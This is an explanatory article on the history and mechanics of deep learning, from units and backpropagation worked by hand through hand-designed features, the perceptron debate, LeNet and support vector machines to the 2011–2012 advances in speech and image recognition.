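# Artificial neural networks and deep learning since 2011: what drove the shift to learned representations

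## How does a neural network learn from examples?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. A network for recognising photographs takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a score for each category, such as "cat" or "dog". Deep learning uses networks that pass their input through many successive stages, called layers. Between about 2011 and 2015, such networks, trained on large collections of examples, displaced systems that relied on hand-designed features, first in speech and image recognition and then in most of artificial intelligence. In the older systems, a person wrote rules for what to measure in the input, such as how many edges run in each direction in a patch of an image, and training determined only how much each measurement counted. Training a deep network also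 determines what to measure.

### Units, weights and layers

The building block of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function. With three inputs:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + b, and the output is f(z).

*Neural Networks*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2024) textbook on language processing, gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.87. The unit's activation function is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0.87 into 0.70. Training adjusts the bias as well as the weights, so a count of a network's weights normally includes the biases.

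The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a simpler activation function that has largely replaced the sigmoid inside networks. It computes max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Its slope is therefore 1 or 0, whereas the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25 and falls towards 0 at both ends. This difference matters because training depends on these slopes.

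A layer is a set of units computed together from the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Any layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. The depth of a network is the number of layers with weights, so the raw input does not count. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, which is called a representation of that input. If one number in the list, or one direction (a fixed weighted combination of the numbers), tracks a property of the input, that property is called a feature.

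Neural networks have hidden layers because a weighted sum of the inputs cannot represent many relationships. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with body temperature. In a weighted sum, a higher temperature must either always raise the estimated health risk or always lower it, but the actual risk rises in both directions away from 37°C. A person can fix this model by giving it a hand-designed feature, the distance from 37°C, instead of the temperature. No similar fix exists for telling cats from dogs in photographs, because what a pixel's brightness indicates depends on the pixels around it, in ways that nobody can write down as a formula.

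### What a hidden layer does: exclusive-or

The smallest case of the same difficulty is the exclusive-or function. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A single weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose the output is 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so b is at most zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w1 + b and w2 + b are both above zero, and so is their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b. Since b is at most zero, subtracting it once leaves w1 + w2 + b above zero too. The input (1, 1) therefore gives 1, when it should give 0. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two that should give 1, which lie on one diagonal, from the other two.

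Two hidden units are enough to get round this:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1, x2 | h1, h2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The output y is still only a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of the original inputs cannot compute exclusive-or. The hidden layer, shown in the middle column, makes this possible by describing the input differently. h1 is the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is 1 only when both are on. The two cases that should give 1 are now the same point, (1, 0), which a straight line can separate from the other two points. The pair (h1, h2) is a representation, and h1 and h2 are its features.

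The activation function is necessary here. Without the two ReLUs, y would be (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2, a plain weighted sum that gives 2 for the input (0, 0). The same happens at any depth because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a network without a nonlinear activation function between its layers can do no more than a single layer.

With a nonlinear activation function, a single hidden layer can in principle approximate practically any function, given enough units, but the right weights still have to be found. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the fact that a programming language can express any computable program, which doesn't help anyone write the program they want. A person can work out the weights for exclusive-or with a pencil, but a photograph classifier has millions, so it needs a procedure to find them.

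### Loss, and one step of training by hand

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the examples. If the output is a quantity, such as a price, a common loss is half the squared difference between the output and the correct value, called the target. The textbook chapter *Shallow Networks and Shallow Learning* derives this loss by assuming that the targets scatter around the right outputs in a bell curve. Under that assumption, the weights that make the observed targets most probable are the ones with the smallest squared error.

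When a network sorts inputs into categories, its last layer usually ends in a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with six categories, the highest score, 3.2, becomes a probability of 0.74, and a score of −1.1 becomes 0.01. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. It is about 0.3 if that probability is 0.74 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The number of mistakes would not work as the loss, because a tiny change to a weight nearly always leaves that number unchanged and so doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

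Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the weights, working from the output back towards the input.

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows the whole of it. There are no biases, and the output is a plain product:

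h = ReLU(w1·x), y = w2·h.

Let x = 2, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 1, and let the target be 3. In the forward pass, w1·x is 1, so h is 1 and the output y is 1. The output is 2 too low, so the loss, which is half the squared error, is 2.

The calculation now runs backwards from the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to y is the output minus the target, 1 − 3 = −2, so raising y slightly would lower the loss by about twice as much. Since y is w2 times h, a small change in w2 changes y by h times as much. Here h is 1, so the gradient for w2 is −2 × 1 = −2. To reach w1, the calculation goes back one more stage. A change in h changes y by w2 times as much, so the gradient for h is −2 × 1 = −2. The total w1·x was positive, so the slope of the ReLU is 1 and the gradient stays at −2. A change in w1 changes w1·x by x times as much, and x is 2, so the gradient for w1 is −2 × 2 = −4. The only calculus involved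 is the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes along a path. As a check, raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the loss from 2 to about 1.996, a drop of about four times the increase in w1.

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should increase. The size of each increase is the size of the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, a number the designer chooses. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.4 to 0.9 and w2 rises by 0.2 to 1.2. The same input now gives h = 1.8 and y = 2.16, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.35. A second step from the new values brings the output to about 2.98.

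The learning rate needs care because a gradient gives the slope only at the present weights, and the slope can be different after a large step. With a rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the first step would have changed w1 to 4.5 and w2 to 3, giving an output of 27 and a loss of 288.

The starting weights also matter. If w1 had started at −0.5, the total would have been −1, the ReLU would have output 0, and both gradients would have been exactly 0, so training on this one example could not have started. A milder version of this problem gets worse as networks get deeper, because the gradient of an early weight is a product that includes a factor from every later layer, and a product of many small factors approaches 0.

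Backpropagation is practical because it finds every gradient with one sweep forward through the network and one sweep back. It computes the slope at each unit once and reuses it for everything further back. Nudging each weight in turn and running the network again would give the same gradients, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for a single step. Backpropagation does need memory to store the intermediate values (h in the example) from the forward sweep, because the backward sweep uses them.

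### From one example to many

A training set, the collection of examples used in training, can contain millions of examples, and a change to the weights that reduces the loss on one example may increase it on another. Training aims to reduce the average loss over all of them. Computing that average for every small step would be wasteful, so stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, updates all the weights and moves on to the next batch. Each step follows only an estimate of the true gradient, and some steps increase the overall loss. But each step needs little computation, so a training run can take a great many of them.

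Training begins from small random weights, which make the hidden units in a layer differ from one another. Training can then increase these differences. If two hidden units in the same layer started with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would produce the same output and receive the same gradients, so they would stay identical. A whole layer that started this way would be no more useful than a single unit.

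The loss depends only on the network's final output, and backpropagation turns the error there into a small correction for every earlier weight. This procedure doesn't specify what a hidden unit should compute. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) reported that the hidden units come to represent important features of the task as the weights change. They singled out this ability to create useful new features as the difference between backpropagation and simpler learning methods. The last layer of a trained classifier still computes a weighted sum followed by a softmax, much as in the exclusive-or network. The earlier layers turn the input into a learned representation for which a weighted sum is good enough.

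### Memorising and generalising

A low loss on the training set is easy to achieve and is weak evidence that a network will work on new examples. A lookup table that stores every training image with its label makes no mistakes on those images but can only guess at any other. Users want a network to generalise, which means performing well on examples that were not used in training. A network overfits when it fits the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones, for instance by relying on marks that happen to distinguish the training pictures.

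To tell the two apart, researchers keep some examples out of training and use them as a test set. The share of these that the finished network gets wrong is an estimate of its error on new examples from the same source. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with n test examples, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most the square root of 0.25/n. About 2,500 examples are therefore enough to bring the standard deviation down to one percentage point, and about 10,000 to be 95 per cent sure that the measured rate is within a point of the true one. A stricter calculation, which does not rely on large-sample approximations, gives about 15,000. Many well-known test sets have around 10,000 examples, yet researchers regularly celebrate improvements of a percentage point or less. Such a claim can still be sound where errors are rare, because the standard deviation is then smaller.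 For a classifier that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it is only about a tenth of a point on 10,000 examples.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the network. If a designer looks at the test score, changes something and tests again, the assumption fails. Among twenty candidates tested on the same examples, at least one is quite likely to get a misleadingly high score by luck. Designers therefore usually compare versions and choose settings such as the learning rate on a third collection of examples, the validation set, and leave the test set alone until the end.

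### Convolution and pooling

In the layers described so far, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. This is impractical for images because it requires too many weights, all of which must be learned from examples. Connecting a photograph of one million pixels to a hidden layer of a thousand units takes a billion weights, and a hidden layer with one unit per pixel would take a trillion.

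Convolutional networks avoid this by building in two assumptions about images. One is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so its detector can use the same weights at every position. The other is that the first features worth detecting are local, so each unit needs only a small window of pixels. Zhang and colleagues show that together these assumptions reduce the million million weights to a few hundred at most.

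The small set of shared weights is called a filter. Convolution slides the filter across the image one pixel at a time. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. If a 2 × 2 filter has the weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and lies over pixels with the values 0, 1, 3, 4, the result is 0 + 1 + 6 + 12 = 19. The results form a grid, called a feature map, which records how strongly each part of the image matches the filter.

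A filter with only two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, can detect vertical edges. It subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. If every row of an image reads 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, a dark band on a white background, the filter turns each row into 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0. The result is 0 where neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 at the step from white to dark, and −1 at the step from dark to white. The filter does not detect horizontal edges.

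A person designed that filter, but training can also find it. Zhang and colleagues started with two random weights, gave the program the striped image and the correct edge map, and ran ten steps of gradient descent on the squared error. The loss fell from 19.3 after the second step to 0.38 after the tenth, when the weights were 1.05 and −0.92. This is easier than the real task because the program was given the correct edge map, which someone who already knew about edges had to supply. When a network trains on labelled photographs, no one supplies the correct output for any filter. The only target is each photograph's label, so backpropagation has to carry the error in the network's final output back to the first layer.

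A convolutional layer normally has many filters, each with its own feature map, and each filter in the next layer takes all of those maps as input. Units in deeper layers also depend on larger patches of the original image. A unit that applies a 2 × 2 filter to the output of another 2 × 2 filter depends on a 3 × 3 patch, and further layers enlarge the patch. Early layers can therefore respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger arrangements of them.

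Many networks place a pooling layer, which has no weights, between convolutions. It divides each feature map into small windows and keeps one number from each, most often the largest (max-pooling). This makes the maps smaller and the result less sensitive to small shifts in position, though some shifts still change it. In the striped image, a ReLU turns the filter's output into 0 1 0 0 0 0 0. Taking the larger number from each successive pair, and dropping the unpaired last number, gives 1 0 0. If the dark band moves one pixel to the left, the 1 moves from second place to first, and the pooled row is still 1 0 0. If the band moves one pixel to the right, the 1 moves into the next pair and the pooled row becomes 0 1 0.

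### What the designer specifies

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four explicit components: an architecture (the kinds of layers and how they connect), a dataset, a loss, and an update rule, such as gradient descent with a given learning rate and method of drawing the starting weights. People choose all four, and their choices can encode a good deal of knowledge. Using a convolutional layer, for example, builds in the assumption that position hardly matters and that neighbouring pixels are related. If that is false of the data, the network may struggle to fit even its training examples.

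A designer decides that a layer will have 256 filters of a certain size, but training determines which features they respond to, such as vertical edges or fur. In the exclusive-or network, we could say what each hidden unit stood for because a person had picked the weights with that in mind. Training picks weights for their effect on the loss and doesn't label what the units stand for. Simon and colleagues point out that every weight, unit output and gradient can be measured at every step of training, but that their number and the way they interact make the network hard to understand.

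## What did recognition systems rely on before features were learned?

Older image and speech recognisers used hand-designed features only in their first stage. The later stages learned from examples, and some of them did so without labels.

### From a photograph to a label

Image recognition systems usually started with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which describes a small square patch by the directions of the edges in it. At each pixel, the program measures how brightness changes across and up the patch. If brightness rises by 3 from left to right and by 4 from bottom to top, the change has a strength of 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²) and points 53° above the horizontal. The program divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells and, for each cell, adds up the strengths in each of eight ranges of direction. Sixteen cells with eight totals each give 128 numbers, called a descriptor.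 Brightening every pixel equally doesn't change the descriptor, because it depends only on differences in brightness. Shifting an edge slightly has little effect, because each total covers a whole cell. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) uses similar totals but lays its grid over a larger window, such as one big enough for a standing pedestrian.

A photograph yields thousands of SIFT descriptors, but a classifier needs one list of fixed length. One early method sorted descriptors into typical kinds, called "visual words", and counted how often each occurred. Fisher vectors keep more information than these counts. They start from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes descriptors as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre and a spread. For every cluster, the Fisher vector records the average offset of the image's descriptors from the centre and how their spread differs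 from the cluster's. For example, if descriptors were single numbers, a cluster might have centre 5 and standard deviation 2. An image with descriptors 6, 7 and 8 and another with 2, 3 and 4 would both give a count of three. Their average offsets from the centre are +1 and −1 standard deviations, so their Fisher vectors differ.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives the settings of one such system. The system computes SIFT descriptors at four patch sizes on a grey-scale copy of the image, compresses each from 128 numbers to 80, and fits 256 clusters to the descriptors of the whole training set. With two values per cluster for each of the 80 numbers, a Fisher vector has 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 entries. The system computes a Fisher vector for each of eight areas of the image, joins them, and passes the result to a linear support vector machine,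 a classifier that learns one weight per entry. As late as 2013, *Occupancy Detection in Vehicles Using Fisher Vector Image Representation* described Fisher vectors as having recently become the standard way to combine descriptors.

### From sound to words

Speech recognisers cut a recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. For each frame, the recogniser measures the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. It takes the logarithm of each energy and applies a cosine transform, which summarises the resulting curve by its broad shape. The first dozen or so numbers from the transform are the cepstral coefficients. They reflect the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat, which distinguishes one vowel from another, and leave out most of the detail that comes from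 pitch. Recognisers then add loudness, the rate of change of every number, and the rate of change of that rate, usually for a total of 39 numbers per frame.

The cosine transform also leaves the features nearly uncorrelated. Engineers chose them partly to fit the limits of the next stage, another Gaussian mixture. A Gaussian that ignores correlations needs 78 parameters (39 means and 39 variances), whereas one that models correlations needs 819.

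A hidden Markov model then accounts for timing by representing each speech sound as a chain of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame, the model either stays in its state or moves on, with fixed probabilities. A state with a 0.8 probability of staying lasts five frames on average, or 50 milliseconds. Each state has its own Gaussian mixture, which gives the probability density of the frame's 39 numbers. The score of a path through the states is the product of these densities and the transition probabilities, multiplied by the probability of the word sequence under a separate language model. The recogniser looks for the highest-scoring path, and can do so without trying them all, because among paths that reach the same state at the same frame, only the best so far can belong to the best complete path.

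| Stage | What people designed | What training set |
|---|---|---|
| Image: descriptors | SIFT or HOG rules | Compression from 128 to 80 numbers, without labels |
| Image: pooling | Fisher vector formula, number of clusters | Cluster centres and spreads, without labels |
| Image: classifier | Form of the classifier | One weight per entry, from labels |
| Speech: frames | Cepstral coefficients | Nothing |
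| Speech: sounds | Number of states and clusters | Gaussian mixtures and transition probabilities, from transcribed speech |
| Speech: words | Pronouncing dictionary | Word-sequence probabilities, from text |

A mistake in the final answer could not change the first stage of either pipeline. The image system above discards colour before learning starts, and would still do so however many labelled photographs it was trained on.

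### The perceptron and its critics

Machines that learned from examples with neuron-like units were already decades old. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with participants to recount the history of the best known, the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Its first hardware version had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate "association" units, each wired to at most 40 sensors, and eight outputs. Training changed only the connections from the association units to the outputs, so the perceptron also relied on fixed features. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guaranteed that if some setting of those connections classified every training example correctly, the learning rule would find one in a finite number of steps.

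In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined what such a machine can compute when each association unit takes input from only a small part of the image. They proved that determining whether the number of dark pixels is odd or even requires at least one unit that takes input from every pixel. They also proved that no perceptron whose units each cover a limited area can determine whether a figure is in one piece. Their argument uses a figure in two pieces that is too long for any unit to cover both ends. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. If a positive total means "one piece" and the original figure scores −1, changing the left end must add more than 1, and so must changing the right end. Since no unit covers both ends, changing both adds both amounts, and the total is above 1, which wrongly indicates one piece.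 This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof for networks that learn more than one layer of weights, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called settling the question an important research problem. Researchers already knew that an extra layer could compute exclusive-or, but they had no good way to train it. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and that the simple perceptron was only a first step. This was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it didn't solve the training problem.

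Olazaran places the crisis in neural network research in 1965 and 1966, before Minsky and Papert's book appeared in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was then moving into signal processing, and the Stanford Research Institute's group lost its funding for networks and turned to robotics. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until his death in 1971, but he had failed to attract large grants well before 1969. These dates don't fit the common story that the book killed the field and that researchers abandoned neural networks until the 1980s. Minsky and Papert's arguments were already circulating by the mid-1960s, however, so they may have contributed to the crisis.

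Research on neural networks continued in the 1970s. Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw worked on them in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun'ichi Amari in Japan. Much of this work dealt with memory or the brain. Research came closer to stopping within the field of artificial intelligence in the United States, where the leading centres and their main military funder had settled on programs that manipulate symbols by rules.

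Olazaran argues that Minsky and Papert's results did not require this rejection of neural networks as a whole. This is logically correct, because limits on networks with one learned layer do not imply any limits on networks with two. But several groups had tried for years to train multilayer machines with little success, so a funder in 1966 had reason to doubt that more money would help.

### Who had backpropagation first?

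Rosenblatt had described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962, but without a theory of how well it would work. One obstacle was that the units in early networks used a step function, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, so the chain rule gives a gradient of 0 for the weights in earlier layers.

Control engineers used related calculations in the 1960s. In 1970, the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in a master's thesis, as an efficient way to compute derivatives through a long chain of operations. Linnainmaa wanted to trace rounding errors and did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, wanted to use it for networks. Werbos told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, with smooth units in place of step functions, and that Minsky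 dismissed it. Minsky remembered the idea and had thought it impractical, because it learned slowly and could get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though better settings exist. Werbos's 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting instead, and a 1982 paper suggested using it for networks.

David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at similar techniques around 1985. Rumelhart told Olazaran that he, Hinton and Williams did not know of Werbos's work when they published theirs in 1986. Linnainmaa therefore has the earlier claim to the algorithm, and Werbos has the earlier claim to proposing its use in neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams persuaded other researchers to adopt the algorithm by showing that hidden units trained with it develop useful features.

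### Reading zip codes in 1989

At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, combined a neural network with classical techniques and chose the weights of the first layers by hand. A year later, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained every layer of a convolutional network by backpropagation. The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights. They used 7,291 digits for training and 2,007 for testing, all taken from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and scaled to 16 × 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the data and lasted three days on a workstation (a modern laptop needs about 90 seconds). The trained network misread 0.14 per cent of the training digits and 5.0 per cent of the test digits.

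People still designed much of the system by hand. Postal contractors had written the software that located each zip code and separated its digits, and the network's designers had built in local connections and shared weights. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues traced about half the errors of a later version to faulty separation of the digits and another quarter to wrong labels. That version had only 2,578 separate weights. Its error rate of 3.4 per cent overstates the improvement on handwriting, because the test set also included 700 printed digits, all of which it read correctly. On the handwritten digits alone, the error rate works out at about 4.6 per cent.

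### The case for fixed features

Many researchers in the 1990s preferred support vector machines. For two categories, labelled t = +1 and t = −1, a support vector machine computes a weighted sum w·x + b and chooses w and b to minimise

½|w|² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − t(w·x + b)).

The sum penalises training examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term favours a wide margin between the categories, and the designer picks C to balance the two. As a function of the weights, this expression is shaped like a single bowl, so it has one best solution and no other local minima.

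A weighted sum of the raw inputs can't compute exclusive-or, but a weighted sum that includes their product can, as in x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Support vector machines can use very many such products without listing them, because training uses only the dot products between examples, and a formula called a kernel gives these directly. For two examples x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the dot product is 5, and its square, 25, is the dot product of the longer lists (x1², √2·x1·x2, x2²) and (y1², √2·y1·y2, y2²). An image of 400 pixels has more than a billion products of up to four pixels, and a kernel accounts for all of them with one dot product and one power. The designer determines these features by choosing the kernel. Vladimir Vapnik's theory guarantees that a wide margin between the classes limits how far the error on new examples can exceed the training error, even with a billion features.

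In 1995, LeCun, Jackel, Vapnik and colleagues compared these methods in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, using 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 are convolutional networks that succeeded the 1989 design.

| Method | Test error | Training time | Time per digit | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 10 days | 2 s | 11 MB |
| Fully connected network | 1.6% | 7 days | 0.1 s | 0.49 MB |
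| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.03 s | 0.07 MB |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.04 s | 0.24 MB |

The support vector machine matched LeNet 4 without using any knowledge of images. LeCun and colleagues noted that it would have done just as well with the pixels of every image shuffled in the same way. LeNet 5 did slightly better, but its training set also included artificially distorted copies of the digits.

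Preferring fixed features made sense where data were scarce. The 1989 network's error was 5.0 per cent on new digits and 0.14 per cent on its training digits, a gap one would expect from too few examples. Computing power was just as much a limit. LeCun and colleagues estimated that, five years earlier, a network as complex as LeNet 5 would have needed several months of training and more data than anyone had.

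Training a support vector machine does find a single best solution, but that solution is best only for the given features, which may be poor. The convolutional networks had no such guarantee and still matched or beat the support vector machine. Networks with many more layers were hard to train, however, because their gradients shrank as they passed back through the layers.

Of the reasons for rejecting neural networks, the theoretical one was the weakest. The fully connected network had about 123,300 weights, twice as many as training examples, and by the usual reasoning should have overfitted badly, but its error rate was 1.6 per cent. LeCun and colleagues called this something of a mystery. They guessed that training starts with small weights, which make the network behave almost like a single layer, and that the network becomes able to fit complicated patterns only as the weights grow.

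They also expected the networks' advantage to grow as databases got larger. Their support vector machine had to compare each digit with about 25,000 stored training examples to classify it, whereas a trained network needs only its weights.

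## What changed in speech and image recognition between 2006 and 2012?

In the early 2000s, shrinking gradients still made networks with many layers hard to train. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, avoided this problem by training one layer at a time, without labels, so that no gradient had to cross the whole network. This method became known as unsupervised pretraining.

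### Pretraining one layer at a time

Their building block, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has a layer of visible units that hold the data and a layer of hidden units, and every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Given an image, the program turns each hidden unit on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its weighted sum. It then uses the same weights in reverse to redraw the image from the hidden units, and computes the hidden units again from the redrawn image. The weight between a pixel v and a hidden unit h changes by

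learning rate × (v·h for the real image − v·h for the redrawn image).

Suppose the pixel and the hidden unit are both on for the real image, but the pixel is off in the redrawn one. The difference is 1 − 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.1, and the hidden unit becomes more likely to switch that pixel on next time. If the real and redrawn images agree, the weight doesn't change. Once a layer can redraw its input fairly well, the program freezes that layer's weights and trains the next layer on its outputs. A final stage, fine-tuning, adjusts all the layers together. Most later researchers fine-tuned with labels and ordinary backpropagation, so for them pretraining was a way to get better starting weights than random ones.

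Hinton and colleagues tested a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.25 per cent of the 10,000 test images, compared with 1.4 per cent for the best support vector machine and 1.5 per cent for the best networks trained by backpropagation alone. The lead over the support vector machine was about 15 images, too few to persuade other researchers. None of these methods used information about which pixels are neighbours, and convolutional networks, which do, already had lower error rates.

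Pretraining attracted researchers because it seemed to make deep networks usable. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, trace the revival of these networks to a 2006 result by Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. They had pretrained deep autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it, and got results that backpropagation alone could not match. Pretraining could also use unlabelled data, which is far easier to collect than labelled data.

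### Speech recognition

The new speech recognisers kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. The replacement was a neural network that took eleven successive frames of sound as input and gave a probability for each state the middle frame might belong to. The hidden Markov model uses the probability of the sound given the state, so the recogniser divides each output by how common the state is. If the network gives state A a probability of 0.2 and state B 0.3, but A makes up 10 per cent of all frames and B 30 per cent, the scores are 2 and 1, and A fits the sound better.

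George Dahl, a Toronto student interning at Microsoft, tried this with colleagues on 24 hours of spoken business searches from users of the Bing mobile application. The best Gaussian system got 63.8 per cent of the test sentences entirely right and the network 69.6 per cent, which is 16 per cent fewer errors. No system could have scored above 94 per cent, because the other sentences contained words outside the vocabulary.

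Dahl and colleagues also varied the design on a separate development set, where the Gaussian system scored 65.5 per cent. A network with one hidden layer, a kind that researchers had known for twenty years, scored 59.3 per cent when its outputs represented states of speech sounds regardless of context. It beat the Gaussian system, with 68.1 per cent, when its outputs represented 761 finer states that also depended on the neighbouring sounds. Five hidden layers raised this to 70.3 per cent. A single very wide layer with slightly more weights than the five together reached only 68.6 per cent, so the benefit of depth did not come from size alone. Pretraining added 1.4 points in a network with two hidden layers.

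The larger test was Switchboard, a public collection of recorded telephone conversations. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the word error rate from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. (The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken.) Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint review by research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, give the steps in between:

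| System | Training speech | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 27.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer, one frame | 309 hours | 29.4% |
| Same, with eleven frames | 309 hours | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, pretrained | 309 hours | 19.6% |
| Same, with frame labels recomputed | 309 hours | 18.6% |
| Same, with about two thirds of weights set to zero | 309 hours | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 hours | 18.6% |

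The network matched a more elaborate Gaussian system trained on more than six times as much speech. The largest single gain, 6.1 points, came from replacing one hidden layer with seven while keeping the number of weights the same. Pretraining accounted for less than one point of that gain.

Neural networks also made fewer errors than Gaussian systems on the review's other tasks. On English broadcast news, with 50 hours of training speech, the error rate fell only from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent. It fell from 52.3 to 47.6 per cent on YouTube videos and from 16.0 to 12.3 per cent on Google's voice input, even though the company's full-scale Gaussian system had been trained on more data than the network.

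The four groups later credited most of the gain to the neighbouring frames and the finer states, and not to pretraining, the technique that had drawn researchers back to deep networks. Careful scaling of the random starting weights gave much of the same benefit as pretraining with less effort. The Switchboard figures suggest that depth deserves credit too, though a deeper network may simply make better use of the extra frames.

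Speech recognisers still used hand-designed features. The Bing network took in the usual cepstral coefficients, and the old Gaussian systems supplied the state labels for every frame of training speech. But some of this design work was becoming unnecessary. Google's network worked directly on the energies in 40 frequency bands, without the cosine transform that had suited the features to Gaussian mixtures. On TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences, error fell from 22.4 to 20.7 per cent with a similar change of input, though that network also had eight layers instead of six. Hinton and colleagues report that engineered corrections for differences between speakers helped shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because the lower layers of a deep network learn similar corrections.

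### Cireşan's networks on graphics processors

Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, trained networks without pretraining. They relied on graphics processors (GPUs), chips built for video games that carry out many identical calculations at once. Until 2007, as they recall in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), running a network on a GPU required rewriting the calculation as graphics operations. Newer programming tools made this unnecessary.

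Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, trained convolutional networks with max-pooling by plain backpropagation from random weights. On MNIST, the error fell from 1.02 per cent with two hidden layers to 0.35 per cent with seven. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories, the error was 19.5 per cent, the best published result at the time. On NORB, a set of pictures of toys with only five training objects per category, a fixed layer of hand-designed contrast filters still cut the error from 4.7 to 2.5 per cent. The same filters made little or no difference on the more varied collections.

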